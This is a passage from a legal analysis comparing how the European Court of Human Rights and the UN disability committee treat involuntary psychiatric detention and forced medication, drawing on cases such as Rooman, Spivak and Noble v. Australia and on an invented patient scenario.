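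These cases did not settle what happens when the institution is of the right kind but the patient gets no therapy there. René Rooman, a member of Belgium's German-speaking minority, was in that position. Belgian courts convicted him in 1997 of sexual offences against children, theft and other crimes. He committed further offences in prison, and in 2003 a court ordered his psychiatric confinement. In January 2004, shortly before his prison terms ran out, he entered a secure psychiatric institution at Paifve, in the French-speaking part of the country. He spoke only German, and the director later admitted that Paifve employed no German-speaking doctor, therapist or psychologist.

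A psychiatrist reported in 2005 that Rooman needed years of therapy, in German, for a paranoid psychosis. In 2006 the Belgian board responsible for his detention described him as "abandoned to his fate without any treatment" and called the detention unlawful. But it kept refusing to release him, because he was still dangerous and Belgium had no secure German-language institution. By 2010 the board was complaining that it had no power to make the minister act. That year an outside psychologist who spoke German began to see him, then stopped after a few months because the state was late paying her. Her visits resumed in 2014, stopped at the end of 2015 and started again in August 2017.

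A month before that, a Chamber of the Court had ruled on his case. It found a breach of Article 3 of the ECHR for inhuman or degrading treatment, but by six votes to one it found no breach of Article 5(1), since Paifve was a suitable kind of institution. In *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019), the Grand Chamber disagreed about Article 5(1). It held that detention under Article 5(1)(e) has to serve the patient's treatment as well as the protection of society, and that the need to protect society does not excuse a failure to treat the patient. Whether an institution is appropriate therefore depends on what it does for the particular patient, so a prison can be acceptable if the care is adequate and even a specialised psychiatric hospital can fall short.

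Under *Rooman* the authorities must offer an individual programme that prepares the patient for possible release. Appointments with doctors and a supply of medication are not enough. The Court leaves the content of the therapy to the state, however, and requires serious efforts, whether or not they succeed. The duty applies even if the disorder seems incurable, so it also covers patients like the one in *Hutchison Reid*. (In the same passage the Grand Chamber declined to read the Committee's ban on impairment-based detention into Article 5.)

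Rooman's detention was therefore unlawful from the beginning of 2004 until August 2017, although at first sight it met all three Winterwerp criteria. Belgium was holding him because he was dangerous while withholding therapy that might have made him less dangerous. After August 2017 the detention was lawful again, because the authorities had made a German-speaking psychologist, psychiatrist and welfare officer available and he had not cooperated much with them. The Court denied that patients have a general right to treatment in their own language, but it was unsympathetic to the government's excuse because German is an official language of Belgium and the Belgian board had recognised his right to treatment in German.

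The judgment did not free Rooman. A state that has breached Article 5(1) by withholding therapy can end the breach by providing it, without releasing the patient. This is sensible when the patient is dangerous, but it also means that a state may have to do little more than pay compensation for thirteen years of neglect. A Belgian court had already awarded Rooman 75,000 euros for the years 2010 to 2014, and the state appealed.

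On 4 June 2026 the Court decided two cases about ordinary prisons in Italy. *Affaire Albertani c. Italie* (2026) concerned Stefania Albertani, who had killed her sister and tried to kill her mother. In 2011 an Italian judge found that she had been partly unable to understand and control her actions. He sentenced her to twenty years but sent her first to a judicial psychiatric hospital, a secure hospital for offenders. In 2014 another judge kept her in the hospital because he found that, although she had improved, she was still too unwell for prison and at high risk of self-harm.

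Italy was then closing all its judicial psychiatric hospitals. Their replacements took only people held under a court order based on dangerousness, and Albertani was no longer held on that basis. In May 2015 the prison administration moved her to San Vittore prison in Milan, although the hospital psychiatrist warned that this would interrupt her therapy and undo four years of progress.

Albertani did fairly well. She studied and worked, and by February 2024 she no longer needed medication. But psychiatrists repeatedly reported that she needed psychotherapy the prison could not adequately provide, and at one stage an outside psychologist treated her free of charge. The Court found breaches of Article 5(1) and Article 3. Italy had planned special mental health units inside prisons for people in her position, but the Court held that these had not made her detention lawful. *Causa Albertani c.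 Italia*, from the lower house of the Italian parliament (Camera dei deputati), summarises the Article 5(1) breach as a transfer to prison without an explicit legal basis.

The finding on Article 3 covers only part of her time in prison. According to Widlas-Klimsiak (2026), in *Providing Psychiatric Care Does Not Justify Imposing It*, the Court rejected the complaint for the period after 24 April 2019 because an Italian Constitutional Court ruling that day had opened a new remedy, which Albertani should have tried. *Andrea Ciotta v. Italy*, decided on the same day as *Albertani*, also concerned a prison that could not deliver the care the Italian authorities themselves thought necessary. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *European Court of Human Rights cases of Albertani v Italy* groups the two judgments as violations of Articles 3 and 5. An ordinary prison can sometimes provide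 appropriate care, as in a Swiss case cited in *Rooman*, so neither judgment means that prison is always the wrong place.

### The patient's right to go back to court

Because a psychiatric patient may recover, a single hearing at the start does not satisfy the right to court review in Article 5(4).

*X v. the United Kingdom* (1981) settled what the reviewing court must be able to do. X had spent some years in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, after wounding a man at work, and had then lived at home under conditions for almost three years. In 1974 his wife reported that he was still deluded and threatening, and the Home Secretary ordered his return to Broadmoor. The Court accepted the recall as an emergency measure but found a problem with how X could challenge it afterwards. He applied for habeas corpus, the traditional English procedure for challenging a detention, but the judges could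 check only whether the Home Secretary had acted within his powers, not whether X was still ill enough to be in hospital. A mental health tribunal could look at the medical evidence but could only advise the Home Secretary, who was free to ignore its advice.

The Court held that neither procedure satisfied Article 5(4). The reviewing body must be independent and able both to examine whether the disorder still justifies confinement and to order the patient's release. Parliament later gave tribunals the power to discharge patients in X's position.

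The Court has never fixed a timetable for reviews and requires only "reasonable intervals". In *Herczegfalvy v. Austria* (1992), it found gaps of fifteen months and two years between decisions too long. Ukrainian law used to provide for a hearing every six months, which the Court called an important safeguard, but only the hospital could ask for one. In *Gorshkov v. Ukraine* (2005), and again in *Spivak v. Ukraine* (2025), the Court held that patients must be able to start a review themselves, without depending on the goodwill of the people detaining them. This goes further than *X*, where the Court required that patients be able to apply themselves at least when there was no automatic judicial review. Ukraine gave patients the right to apply in 2017.

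Regular hearings protect nobody if the judge approves whatever the hospital requests. According to the Ukrainian Ombudsperson, one district court dealt with forty-five patients in a single day, all in their absence and solely on the basis of hospital reports. She also told a newspaper that the hospital had described an 85-year-old woman who was bedridden, blind and almost deaf as a great danger to society. The Court requires that patients be able to put their case, in person or through a representative, and treats a second opinion from a psychiatrist outside the hospital as an important safeguard. Even without expertise in psychiatry, a judge can ask what a patient has done recently that supports the doctors' prediction.

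The European Court of Human Rights does accept careful reviews. In *K.A. v. Austria* (2026), it accepted the continued confinement of a man convicted of numerous acts of domestic violence, because the Austrian courts had checked that his disorder persisted against an up-to-date medical assessment. Albertani, by contrast, had no court to review her detention. When her lawyer argued in 2017 that prison was incompatible with her condition, the president of the Milan court responsible for sentences closed the file, saying there was nothing to decide. The Court found a breach of Article 5(4) in her case too.

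### Treatment against the patient's will

Confining a patient and injecting them with drugs are separate interferences, but doctors in many countries have treated permission to confine as permission to inject. The Court at first deferred to doctors. István Herczegfalvy, the applicant in the Austrian case about review intervals, was a violent patient who went on hunger strike. Hospital staff force-fed him, gave him neuroleptics (antipsychotic drugs) against his will and kept him handcuffed to a bed for weeks. The Court held that a measure which is a "therapeutic necessity" under established principles of medicine cannot, in principle, be inhuman or degrading. It required this necessity to be shown convincingly, and it found the time in handcuffs worrying. But it accepted the Austrian government's medical case because the evidence did not disprove it, and found no breach of Article 3.

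The rule in *Herczegfalvy* is narrower than it is usually taken to be. It covers patients "entirely incapable of deciding for themselves", for whom doctors are therefore responsible. The Court did not explain what doctors may do to a detained patient who understands the treatment and refuses it.

In *X v. Finland* (2012), the Court examined forced medication under Article 8 of the ECHR, which protects private life, including physical integrity. X therefore did not have to show suffering severe enough for Article 3. She was a paediatrician whom the authorities had committed to a psychiatric hospital after criminal proceedings, and staff injected her when she refused medication. In Finland a committal order automatically authorised treatment, so the treating doctors decided whether to medicate her and she could not ask a court to review their decision. The Court found a breach of Article 8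 because the law did not protect her against arbitrary decisions. It also found a breach of Article 5(1), partly because the hospital extended her confinement without an opinion from an outside psychiatrist.

Thirteen years later the Court heard a much more extreme case. In December 2011 police found Gennadiy Spivak at an acquaintance's home in Ukraine, drunk, injured and covered in blood. They suspected him of attempted murder, and he said he could not remember what had happened. In March 2012 a panel of forensic psychiatrists reported that he had no mental illness and had never had one, but that he had been in a brief "twilight state of consciousness" at the time of the attack. The panel recommended a hospital with ordinary supervision. In October 2012 a criminal court exempted him from responsibility but sent him to a high-security hospital, because nobody could guarantee that the twilight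 state would never return.

He arrived in Dnipro on 6 December 2012, and the psychiatrist on duty noted no symptoms and prescribed nothing. Eight days later he asked for a meeting and complained about conditions on the ward, and staff put him on a neuroleptic. On 25 December he refused to shower because the room was too cold, and a doctor raised the dose. In January staff switched him to injections of another neuroleptic, citing his daily objections to the treatment among their reasons. The hospital diagnosed a personality disorder only in March 2013, three months after the medication began.

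A district court extended Spivak's confinement three times without seeing him, in almost identical decisions. Each time the file held a pre-typed request, with his signature, to hold the hearing without him. He said that the hospital had forced him to sign. In autumn 2014 his mother hired a lawyer, the Ombudsperson took an interest, and Spivak finally attended a hearing. On 13 October the court refused to extend his treatment, noting that the twilight state had never recurred and that he had shown no aggression or delusions. The ruling became final on 24 October, but the hospital kept him until a prosecutor intervened on 28 October. Staff gave him neuroleptics for almost two years, until the day he left.

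On 5 June 2025 the Court found unanimously that Ukraine had violated several articles:

- Article 5(1), by detaining him for four days after the order to stop his treatment became final;
- Article 5(4), because he could not start a review and the reviews that took place were inadequate;
- Article 3, because of the forced medication and the lack of legal protection against it, and separately because of overcrowding and poor conditions;
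- Article 13 together with Article 3, because he had no effective remedy.

The Court awarded him 25,000 euros. In *Spivak* the Court repeated the therapeutic necessity rule but applied it far more strictly than in 1992. Because the hospital had complete control over him, the government had to answer his detailed allegations convincingly, and it did not. The medical file showed that the drugs and doses changed after complaints and arguments, with no sign of psychosis. The Court concluded that the motive appeared to be retaliatory rather than therapeutic.

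The Court's finding under Article 5(1) covers only the last four days of Spivak's confinement, because he complained only about those days under that provision. In its reasoning on Article 3, the Court said that nobody had convincingly shown a medical need to keep him in the hospital, but it did not declare the whole stay unlawful under Article 5(1).

His case is also a poor guide to more ordinary ones, because a healthy man whom staff drug for complaining has little in common with a patient in acute psychosis whose medication relieves it. Under *Spivak*, health or public safety can sometimes outweigh the need for consent, if the treatment is necessary and someone independent can check it. Widlas-Klimsiak warns against treating the judgment as a new, free-standing rule that separates hospital admission from treatment. She thinks it supports the more modest conclusion that a detention order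 does not by itself establish authority to impose a particular drug or dose. That seems right. A statute that required an independent second opinion and let patients challenge their medication promptly would meet most of the objections in *Spivak* and *X v. Finland*, even if it allowed treatment without consent.

Fiala-Butora counts the separation of detention from treatment among the areas where the CRPD has influenced the Court. But unlike the Committee, the Court does not require consent for all treatment. He also points out that the Court has never held that compulsory admission as such violates the ECHR.

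The duty to offer therapy is hard to reconcile with the right to refuse it. In *Rooman* the Grand Chamber said that Belgium had to propose suitable treatment but could not impose it on a man capable of consenting, which Belgian law already prohibited. It added that by refusing to cooperate he reduced his chances of improving and so of being released. Such a patient is free to decline therapy in roughly the way a prisoner is free to decline a course that the parole board wants completed. The Court regards this as compatible with consent. Critics of compulsory care can fairly reply that such pressure may be as effective as a forced injection, though the patient still makes the final decision about their own body.

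### The invented case, six weeks later

Suppose the 34-year-old woman in the earlier invented case did come to believe her food was poisoned, and her admission was lawful because her life was at risk. Six weeks later she is eating normally and has regained most of the weight. She repeatedly objects to medication, but staff inject her with the drug that used to make her too drowsy to work. The detention order does not mention medication, and no outside doctor has reviewed the prescription. She sees a psychiatrist once a week but has no treatment plan. National law provides for a court hearing after six months, at the hospital's request.

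A closed hospital ward is the right kind of place to detain her. Medication and weekly appointments would not be enough under *Rooman* indefinitely, but six weeks is early to find a breach on that ground. The review rule already breaches Article 5(4) because she cannot apply to a court herself, and a careful hearing after six months would not remedy that.

The first injections are easier to defend than the later ones. While she was starving because of a delusion, the hospital could probably show a therapeutic necessity, if its records state the diagnosis and the drug's purpose. Now that she can explain her objection to this particular drug, the hospital needs a better reason than the original order, and her case resembles that of the applicant in *X v. Finland* because there is no independent check. Winning on that point would change her medication but would not end her detention. To leave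 the ward, she would have to show a judge, under the third Winterwerp criterion, that her disorder is no longer serious enough to keep her there, even if it persists.

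## Testing a detention against Article 14 as the UN committee reads it

### The test in three steps

Applying Article 14 of the CRPD, as the Committee reads it, takes much less evidence than applying the Winterwerp criteria. The Committee set out its reading in Guidelines that it adopted in 2015 and later annexed to the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *Report of the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2017). It compiled them from its recommendations to individual states, and they come down to a short procedure:

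1. List every ground for the detention, both in the statute and in the decision about this particular person.
2. Ask whether an impairment, actual or perceived, is among those grounds.
3. If it is, stop. The detention is unlawful, whatever the other grounds are.

The Committee treats detention based on an impairment as discrimination and therefore as arbitrary, even if the diagnosis is correct and doctors tried milder measures first, and however ill or dangerous the person is. Under the Winterwerp criteria, a state needs a psychiatric report to confine someone, except briefly in an emergency. That report usually proves a breach of Article 14, because it shows that the authorities relied on an impairment.

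As in Strasbourg, the person must have been detained without their consent. The UN Human Rights Council's *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2019), by Catalina Devandas-Aguilar, then the UN's special rapporteur on disability, gives a definition close to the Court's. Here too, a guardian's signature does not count as consent.

The outcome therefore depends mostly on how the legislature worded the power to detain.

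| Conditions in the law | Invented example | Result on the Committee's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment alone | A court may send anyone with schizophrenia to a closed hospital | Unlawful |
| Impairment plus danger or a need for care | A court may do so if a mental disorder makes the person dangerous or puts their health at significant risk | Unlawful |
| Danger, with no mention of impairment | A court may detain anyone who is likely to injure another person seriously | Unsettled |

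In 2017, 111 states reported having a separate mental health law. According to the UN Human Rights Council report, such laws usually require a diagnosis together with either a risk to someone or a need for treatment. Laws that combine impairment with other conditions in this way fail the Committee's test, whatever the facts of an individual case.

### A law that does not mention impairment

The Committee has not said clearly whether a state may detain a disabled person under a disability-neutral law, one whose conditions for detention do not mention disorder or disability. The difficulty is in paragraph 13 of the Guidelines, where the Committee first rejects detaining persons with disabilities because of "the perceived danger they allegedly pose to themselves or to others". Read literally, this would protect a disabled man from a law under which the state could detain his equally dangerous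 but non-disabled neighbour. In the next sentence the Committee lists danger, need for care and "other reasons relating to impairment or health diagnosis". If the words "relating to impairment or health diagnosis" limit the whole list, paragraph 13 covers only danger that the authorities infer from an impairment. But they may limit only the "other reasons".

The narrower interpretation fits the treaty better. Article 14 guarantees liberty "on an equal basis with others", so it would be odd for it to give disabled people an immunity that nobody else has. The Committee adds in paragraph 14 that everyone has a duty to do no harm and that states have "criminal and other laws" to deal with breaches. The word "other" suggests that some non-criminal powers are acceptable if they apply to everybody.

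A neutrally worded power may still fall short, because the Committee also recognises discrimination by effect, where a rule that was not meant to discriminate falls mainly on disabled people. If a court used a general power to detain dangerous people almost entirely against psychiatric patients, the Committee could find a breach of Article 5, the CRPD's equality provision. The place of detention could matter too. Under the UN Human Rights Council report, a detention is disability-specific if it happens somewhere designed mainly for disabled people, so using a neutral power to detain someone in a psychiatric ward would be open to challenge.

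The Committee's country reviews contain the same ambiguity. In 2023 it told Andorra to repeal provisions allowing the detention of disabled people on grounds of impairment "and/or perceived danger", according to the International Disability Alliance (*IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations*, 2024). The "and/or" seems to rule out detention for danger alone, but the Committee was not dealing with a neutral law, since one of the provisions it criticised allowed disabled people to be hospitalised for "therapeutic purposes".

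### How "solely" and "exclusively" dropped out

Apart from the wording of Article 14, the Committee's main argument against mixed grounds comes from the article's drafting history. In 2004 a working group proposed that detention "in no case shall be based on disability". *The Detention of Persons with Psychological Disabilities* (Hatt, 2017), a memorandum from a University of Sussex law clinic, reports that Canada wanted to insert "solely" before "on disability". This would have allowed a state to detain someone for a disability combined with another reason, such as a risk of harm.

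Delegates argued about the word "solely" in New York on 26 August 2004, when Article 14 was still numbered Article 10. According to the United Nations' *Daily summary of discussions related to Article 10* (2004), China and New Zealand supported Canada. South Africa objected that "solely" implied that other kinds of discrimination might be tolerable, and the Disability Caucus, a coalition of disability organisations, strongly opposed the word. The Netherlands, speaking for the European Union, proposed its own text on forced institutionalisation. Thailand welcomed that text but wanted the word "exclusively" removed.

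In January 2005 Japan, Uganda and Norway argued that some people might have to enter institutions against their will, particularly because of a risk of harm. Thailand and Kenya replied that the word "solely" would still allow detention based on disability whenever a government could add a second factor. The Caucus asked whether anyone would accept the same clause with "race" in place of "disability". Australia then suggested a compromise, under which a disability "shall not of itself be a sufficient reason" for detention. Yemen disliked "of itself" and Thailand disliked "sufficient", and both expressions were removed.

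Hatt describes the resulting wording as agreed by the end of that session, but the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2005) prints the old and new wording side by side in square brackets, including "solely" and "exclusively". Delegates had agreed only to use the new sentence as a basis for discussion, and all of them could reopen the matter later. A year later, the United Nations' *Revised Chair's Text* (2006), dated 2 February, had no brackets or qualifier. CRIN, a children's rights network, reported that delegates and disability advocates generally supported its article on liberty.

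Lawyers use drafting history as a supplementary aid, to confirm what a treaty seems to mean or to resolve an ambiguity. Here it is good evidence against reading "solely" back into Article 14. Governments considered the word for well over a year, heard what it would permit, and left it out. They also rejected a proposal from Ireland, supported by Chile and even one disability organisation, to allow detention in exceptional circumstances.

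The drafting history is weaker evidence that the governments meant to abolish their mental health acts. The Committee writes in its Guidelines that states opposed the qualifiers, but several states had asked for them. A government that had wanted "solely" could have accepted the final sentence believing that a disability does not "justify" a detention when the real reason is danger. The surviving words also came from a compromise that, in Australia's first wording, would have allowed detention on mixed grounds. The daily summaries are not official minutes, and the Landmine Survivors Network produced them under a disclaimer.

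The Committee also points to the deletion of a draft clause on periodic review. Civil society groups opposed the clause because, as Devandas-Aguilar explains, it might have implied that states could detain people for a disability as long as a judge reviewed the detention from time to time. Japan objected because it thought that people detained for crimes needed no additional review, and New Zealand because it did not want disabled prisoners to have rights that other prisoners lacked. Neither government's objection concerned an absolute ban, so the deletion is weak evidence that the drafters intended one.

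Overall, the drafting history supports the Committee's reading where a law combines impairment with danger or a need for care. It does not settle whether Article 14 permits disability-neutral laws. If anything, it slightly favours them, because user organisations had complained that "solely" would hold disabled people to a standard of dangerousness that nobody else had to meet.

### The link to legal capacity

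The Committee also reaches this result through Article 12 of the CRPD, which covers legal capacity. The law normally leaves decisions about going into hospital and taking medication to the person concerned. When a judge, doctor or guardian makes such a decision instead, the person loses legal capacity over it. In General Comment No. 1, the Committee concluded that holding disabled people in institutions without their consent, or with only a substitute decision-maker's consent, breaches Articles 12 and 14.

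This argument also counts against laws that confine only people who lack mental capacity. The Committee treats difficulty in weighing a decision as a reason to support the person in making it. Support could mean a friend who comes to appointments, information in plain language, or more time. The supporter must not take over the decision or put undue pressure on the person.

When significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, General Comment No. 1 replaces the "best interests" standard with the "best interpretation of the will and preferences" of the person. For example, a man with advanced dementia may no longer respond to questions but have avoided hospitals all his life. A doctor considering his best interests might admit him because he would be safer there, but someone trying to interpret his will would have to give great weight to how he had lived.

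The best interpretation of a person's will and preferences applies only when their actual will is unknown, so it does not allow anyone to overrule a clear refusal. A patient who says "no" while psychotic has expressed a will. The Court would ask whether the disorder is serious enough to override that refusal, but the Committee does not allow the refusal to be overridden, however serious the disorder.

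### Hospitals, emergencies and crimes

The rest of the Guidelines apply the ban to situations in which states commonly make exceptions, such as compulsory admission for health care. The Committee finds that such an admission, even a short one for observation, breaches Article 14 and also Article 25, which requires free and informed consent to care. The Committee considers that the freedom to make one's own choices includes the freedom to take risks and make mistakes, so a prediction that someone's health will decline cannot justify confinement. In *Plesó*, the Court only required judges to weigh a similar freedom.

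Treatment needs the patient's own consent each time. The Committee regards forced treatment, seclusion and restraint in medical facilities, including restraint by drugs, as incompatible with the ban on torture and ill-treatment in Article 15 of the CRPD. Unlike the Court, it makes no exception for therapeutic necessity. A second opinion or a right of appeal would have answered much of the Court's criticism in *X v. Finland*, but under the Committee's reading neither would make an injection lawful if the patient had refused it.

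The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also allows no exception for emergencies. It requires states to respect legal capacity "at all times, including in emergency and crisis situations", and to make non-medical help available. Under the ECHR, police may take a man in crisis to hospital and get the medical evidence immediately afterwards, whereas under the Guidelines they may only offer to take him.

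The police may still arrest him if he has hit someone. The Committee wants states to use ordinary criminal law against disabled people who harm others, because it thinks mental health laws give them weaker protection than a criminal trial. Prison should be a last resort. A court may use restorative justice or another diversion programme instead, but it may not divert the defendant into compulsory psychiatric care. If he is imprisoned, the state must adapt the conditions to his disability so that he can use the bathrooms, library and workshops as other prisoners can.

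Many legal systems allow a judge to declare a defendant unfit to stand trial, or not responsible for a crime because of insanity, and then order psychiatric detention. The Committee has told states to remove both declarations from their criminal law, and says courts should instead give defendants the support they need to answer the charge. It also wants states to abolish "security measures", the orders under which many countries detain people found not criminally responsible.

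The Committee wants courts to review existing detentions, but a review must aim at the immediate release of anyone held arbitrarily and may never be used to extend the detention. Under the ECHR, a careful judge with a fresh medical report can renew a confinement for another year, as the Austrian courts did in the case of K.A. The Committee would regard that additional year as arbitrary detention.

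### Marlon Noble's ten years in custody

The Committee applied these rules in *Noble v. Australia*. Marlon Noble, an Aboriginal man with a mental and intellectual disability, was 19 when police in Western Australia arrested him in October 2001. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of sexual penetration of a child under 13 and three of indecently dealing with a child aged between 13 and 16. He stayed in prison without bail while psychiatrists assessed him. Two of the three reports the court had in January 2003 concluded that he was unfit to plead. The third recommended further assessment, noting that he seemed to understand the charges and intended to plead not guilty.

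In March 2003 a judge found Noble unfit to stand trial under the state's Mentally Impaired Defendants Act of 1996. There was a case to answer, despite discrepancies in the witnesses' accounts. Noble had a record of increasingly serious offences, and psychiatric evidence suggested that he could not control his impulses. The Act provided for special places of detention, but none existed, so the judge had to choose between prison and release. He chose prison to protect the public, but expressed "deep concern" that it was the wrong environment. He then quashed the indictment, so Noble entered custody without a conviction or a pending charge.

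A review board reported on Noble eight times. It recommended a gradual release, partly because there were too few trained carers outside. In June 2010 a psychologist concluded that he could stand trial if he had suitable help, and his lawyers asked the court to declare him fit. The prosecutor did not want a trial because the evidence was poor and Noble had already been in custody for far longer than any reasonable sentence. The court dismissed the application because the judge had quashed the indictment, and it had no jurisdiction over a man who no longer faced a charge. Noble had therefore lost his chance to plead not guilty.

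In October 2010 the prison also suspended his home leave over a drug test. The first screening was positive for amphetamine, but a more precise test found no illicit drugs. An inquiry later acknowledged that his conviction for the prison offence was wrong.

Noble left prison on 10 January 2012 after, by his account, ten years and three months. He argued that, if convicted, he would probably have been sentenced to two to three years. The median sentence for that category of offence was 24 months in 2003, according to court statistics. He was released on ten conditions, including a ban on alcohol, random testing and advance approval for nights away from home.

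He complained to the Committee that April. Australia replied that the Act treated people differently because they were unfit to stand trial, not because of disability. It added that such laws were common elsewhere, protected the community and contained safeguards.

The Committee ruled in Noble's favour on 2 September 2016. In its *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 of the Optional Protocol* (2016), it found breaches of five articles of the CRPD:

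- Article 5, because the Act suspended his right to a fair trial and so discriminated against him;
- Article 12, because he could not exercise his legal capacity to plead not guilty;
- Article 13, on access to justice, because nobody gave him the support he needed to stand trial;
- Article 14(1)(b), because the authorities had made his disability the "core cause" of his detention;
- Article 15, because of the indefinite detention and repeated violence from other prisoners.

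The release conditions also breached Article 14, because they followed directly from the unlawful detention. One member, Damjan Tatić, agreed about Article 14 but dissented on Articles 12 and 13, because he thought those complaints concerned decisions made before Australia accepted the complaints procedure in 2009.

The Committee told Australia to compensate Noble, reimburse his legal costs, revoke the ten conditions at once and give him support to live in the community. It also told Australia to amend the Act and similar laws across the country, help disabled defendants take part in their trials, and train judges and officials.

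Some of the Committee's reasoning is weakly supported. It accepted Noble's account of frequent assaults without discussing prison records that showed only two minor altercations. It also wrote that he had been in detention for more than thirteen years. That figure seems to come from his lawyers' claim that he was still detained while living under supervision after his release, which the Committee never ruled on.

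The decision is a valuable precedent on Article 14 for detention on mixed grounds. The Australian judge had relied on the seriousness of the allegations and the risk of reoffending as well as on unfitness, and the Committee still found that disability had been used to justify the detention. However, "core cause" is looser than the wording in the Guidelines. It could suggest that impairment has to be the main ground, whereas under the Guidelines it only has to be one of the grounds.

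The case is also an easy one. Noble was in an ordinary prison because there was nowhere else to put him, without a trial or a fixed end to his custody. The Court would very probably have condemned this too, given what it said in *Aerts* about prison wings without proper care. *Noble* is therefore a less useful guide to the detention of a severely ill patient in a good hospital, where the Court and the Committee disagree.

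### The 2022 guidelines and later country reviews

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities adopted its *Guidelines on deinstitutionalization, including in emergencies* in September 2022, after seven regional consultations in which more than 500 disabled people took part. The guidelines define institutionalisation as any detention based on disability, alone or together with other grounds such as care or treatment. Their list of institutions includes psychiatric hospitals, nursing homes, secure dementia wards and group homes.

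Under the 2022 document, releasing people from disability-based detention is an immediate obligation, "not subject to discretionary judicial or administrative procedures". States must also stop new placements at once. A government may not keep a ward open because it has no community services yet or is still rewriting its legislation. Devandas-Aguilar had made the same point in 2019. The state must also provide support, but failing to do so does not excuse it from ending the detention.

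The Committee also rejects the principle of the least restrictive alternative, a safeguard that the Court insisted on in *Plesó*. It lists the principle's use in mental health legislation among the practices that states should avoid, presumably because a law that ranks forms of coercion still authorises coercion. Community treatment orders, which require people to accept treatment while living at home, are unacceptable to the Committee for the same reason.

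The Committee instead wants people to have support they can refuse, such as crisis support, help with housing and household tasks, personal assistance and peer support from people with similar experiences. For people with "distress or unusual perceptions", some of this help must be available outside the health system and without a diagnosis. States should also give people cash, food vouchers and information about services on the day they leave an institution. The Committee even says that a personal crisis should not be treated as a medical problem requiring treatment. Many patients would disagree about their own crises, but under the document they could still ask for a doctor.

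The Committee applied the same reading in its country reviews in 2023 and early 2024. It told Sweden to repeal every law that allows detention on the basis of impairment, including its mental health laws, and noted that a shortage of housing was keeping people in psychiatric institutions longer. It criticised Austria's mental health legislation for relying on a medical model. It objected to forced placement in care homes and psychiatric hospitals in Germany, and to the indefinite detention there of people found unfit to stand trial. It asked Kazakhstan to review the cases of people already in hospitals and social care centres, with the aim of releasing them into the community.

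These recommendations vary little between countries. The International Disability Alliance, a network of disability organisations, mentions only Mauritania as having received no recommendation under Article 14. Rich countries with elaborate safeguards get much the same advice as countries with hardly any. The Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *Involuntary deprivation of liberty and use of coercive methods* records that in 2019 the Committee told Norway to repeal its detention powers, provide remedies for people it had already detained, and end coercion in nursing homes, particularly for residents with dementia. The Committee's position is therefore easy to predict, and a government gets little credit for improving its procedures while it keeps the power to detain.

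### The invented case under Article 14

The 34-year-old woman whom a judge sent to hospital because her schizophrenia put her health at risk would win under this test as well, and much faster. The law the judge applied requires a mental disorder and a significant risk to health. A mental disorder is an impairment, so the detention is unlawful. Nobody has to consider how much weight she has lost, whether she has good reasons for refusing, or how recently a psychiatrist saw her.

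The two tests give different results in the more serious version of the case, where she believes that her food is poisoned and has become so weak that her life is at risk. The Court would very probably uphold the detention, but the Committee would not, because the authorities are using the same statute and her disorder is still one of the grounds. On the Committee's reading, the injections are unlawful from the first dose, including those given while she was starving. Six weeks later she does not have to show that she has recovered, and any judge who reviews the case must order her release.

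The state must then offer her help, and none of it may depend on her taking medication. In the milder version, it could start with the home visits from a nurse that she has already said she would accept. A doctor could discuss a lower dose, another drug or no drug at all. She should be able to bring someone of her choice to appointments, and to talk to a person who has lived through psychosis. If she wants time away from her flat, she should have somewhere to stay that she is free to leave.

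If she thinks her food is poisoned, the same people will find it harder to help. They might bring sealed food, let her choose the shop, eat with her or ask a friend she trusts to cook. They can call an ambulance, but she may refuse to get in. If she loses consciousness and nobody can establish what she wants, they would have to act on the best interpretation of her will. Her earlier willingness to see a nurse is some evidence that she wanted to live and would accept physical care. A hospital would treat any unconscious patient in much the same way, so emergency care at that point need not be based on her schizophrenia.

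The Committee's documents contain no power to hold her while she is conscious and refusing, even if she is likely to die. The Committee does not say this so directly, but it follows from a ban without exceptions and from the Committee's view that disabled people may take risks like anyone else.

The result might be different if national law let the authorities detain anyone whose refusal to eat had put their life in immediate danger. That law would not mention impairment, so her case would depend on the unsettled meaning of paragraph 13. But if courts let political hunger strikers continue and overrode her refusal because it came from a delusion, her impairment would be one of the grounds for the decision, and the detention would fail at the second step.

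## What a state bound by both treaties must do

The Court and the Committee would disagree about detaining the woman who is starving because she thinks her food is poisoned, but this disagreement alone does not prevent a state from complying with both treaties. Article 5 of the ECHR permits such detention but does not require it, so a government that never detained anyone because of an impairment would satisfy both. Similarly, a driver who stays below 80 kilometres an hour obeys both a sign that allows 100 and one that forbids more than 80.

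The treaties conflict only if the ECHR sometimes requires a state to detain someone. The most likely source of such a requirement is Article 2, which protects the right to life.

### Whether the right to life can require detention

Article 2 requires a state to protect life as well as not to take it. Governments must have rules that make hospitals protect their patients, and staff must sometimes take practical steps to protect a particular patient, even from himself. The duty to take such steps arises only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the person's life. They breach it if they fail to do what could reasonably have been expected with the powers they had. The Court adds that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them.

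In *Hiller v. Austria* (2016), a mother argued that a Vienna hospital had given her son too much freedom. Her son, M.K., had paranoid schizophrenia. In March 2010 he attacked a chewing-gum dispenser with a sledgehammer, and a court ordered his compulsory admission. He escaped from the closed ward twice that month. From 2 April he took his medication willingly and seemed much better, so doctors moved him to an open ward and then let him walk alone in the grounds. He always came back until 12 May, when he left the grounds and jumped in front of an underground train, nine days before the court order was due to expire.

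The Court found no breach, by six votes to one. M.K. had shown no sign of suicidal thoughts, so the hospital could not have foreseen his death. The judges approved of the open ward in itself and thought tighter restrictions might have raised problems under other articles, including Article 5.

Judge Sajó agreed with the result but not with the approval. "Precaution is not paternalism", he wrote. He linked the hospital's approach to the Committee's reading of Article 14, and thought that this approach had led to M.K.'s death. That goes too far, because M.K. was in compulsory detention until the day he died, which the Committee would never have allowed, and the hospital was applying an Austrian law that permits only strictly necessary restrictions. Sajó's objection that the hospital had relaxed a judge's order without going back to the judge is stronger.

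Judge Motoc dissented because she thought the majority had asked the wrong question and the hospital should have considered whether a delusion might lead M.K. to harm, even if he did not mean to kill himself. She accepted that a locked ward would have set back his recovery, and called only for some supervision of his walks.

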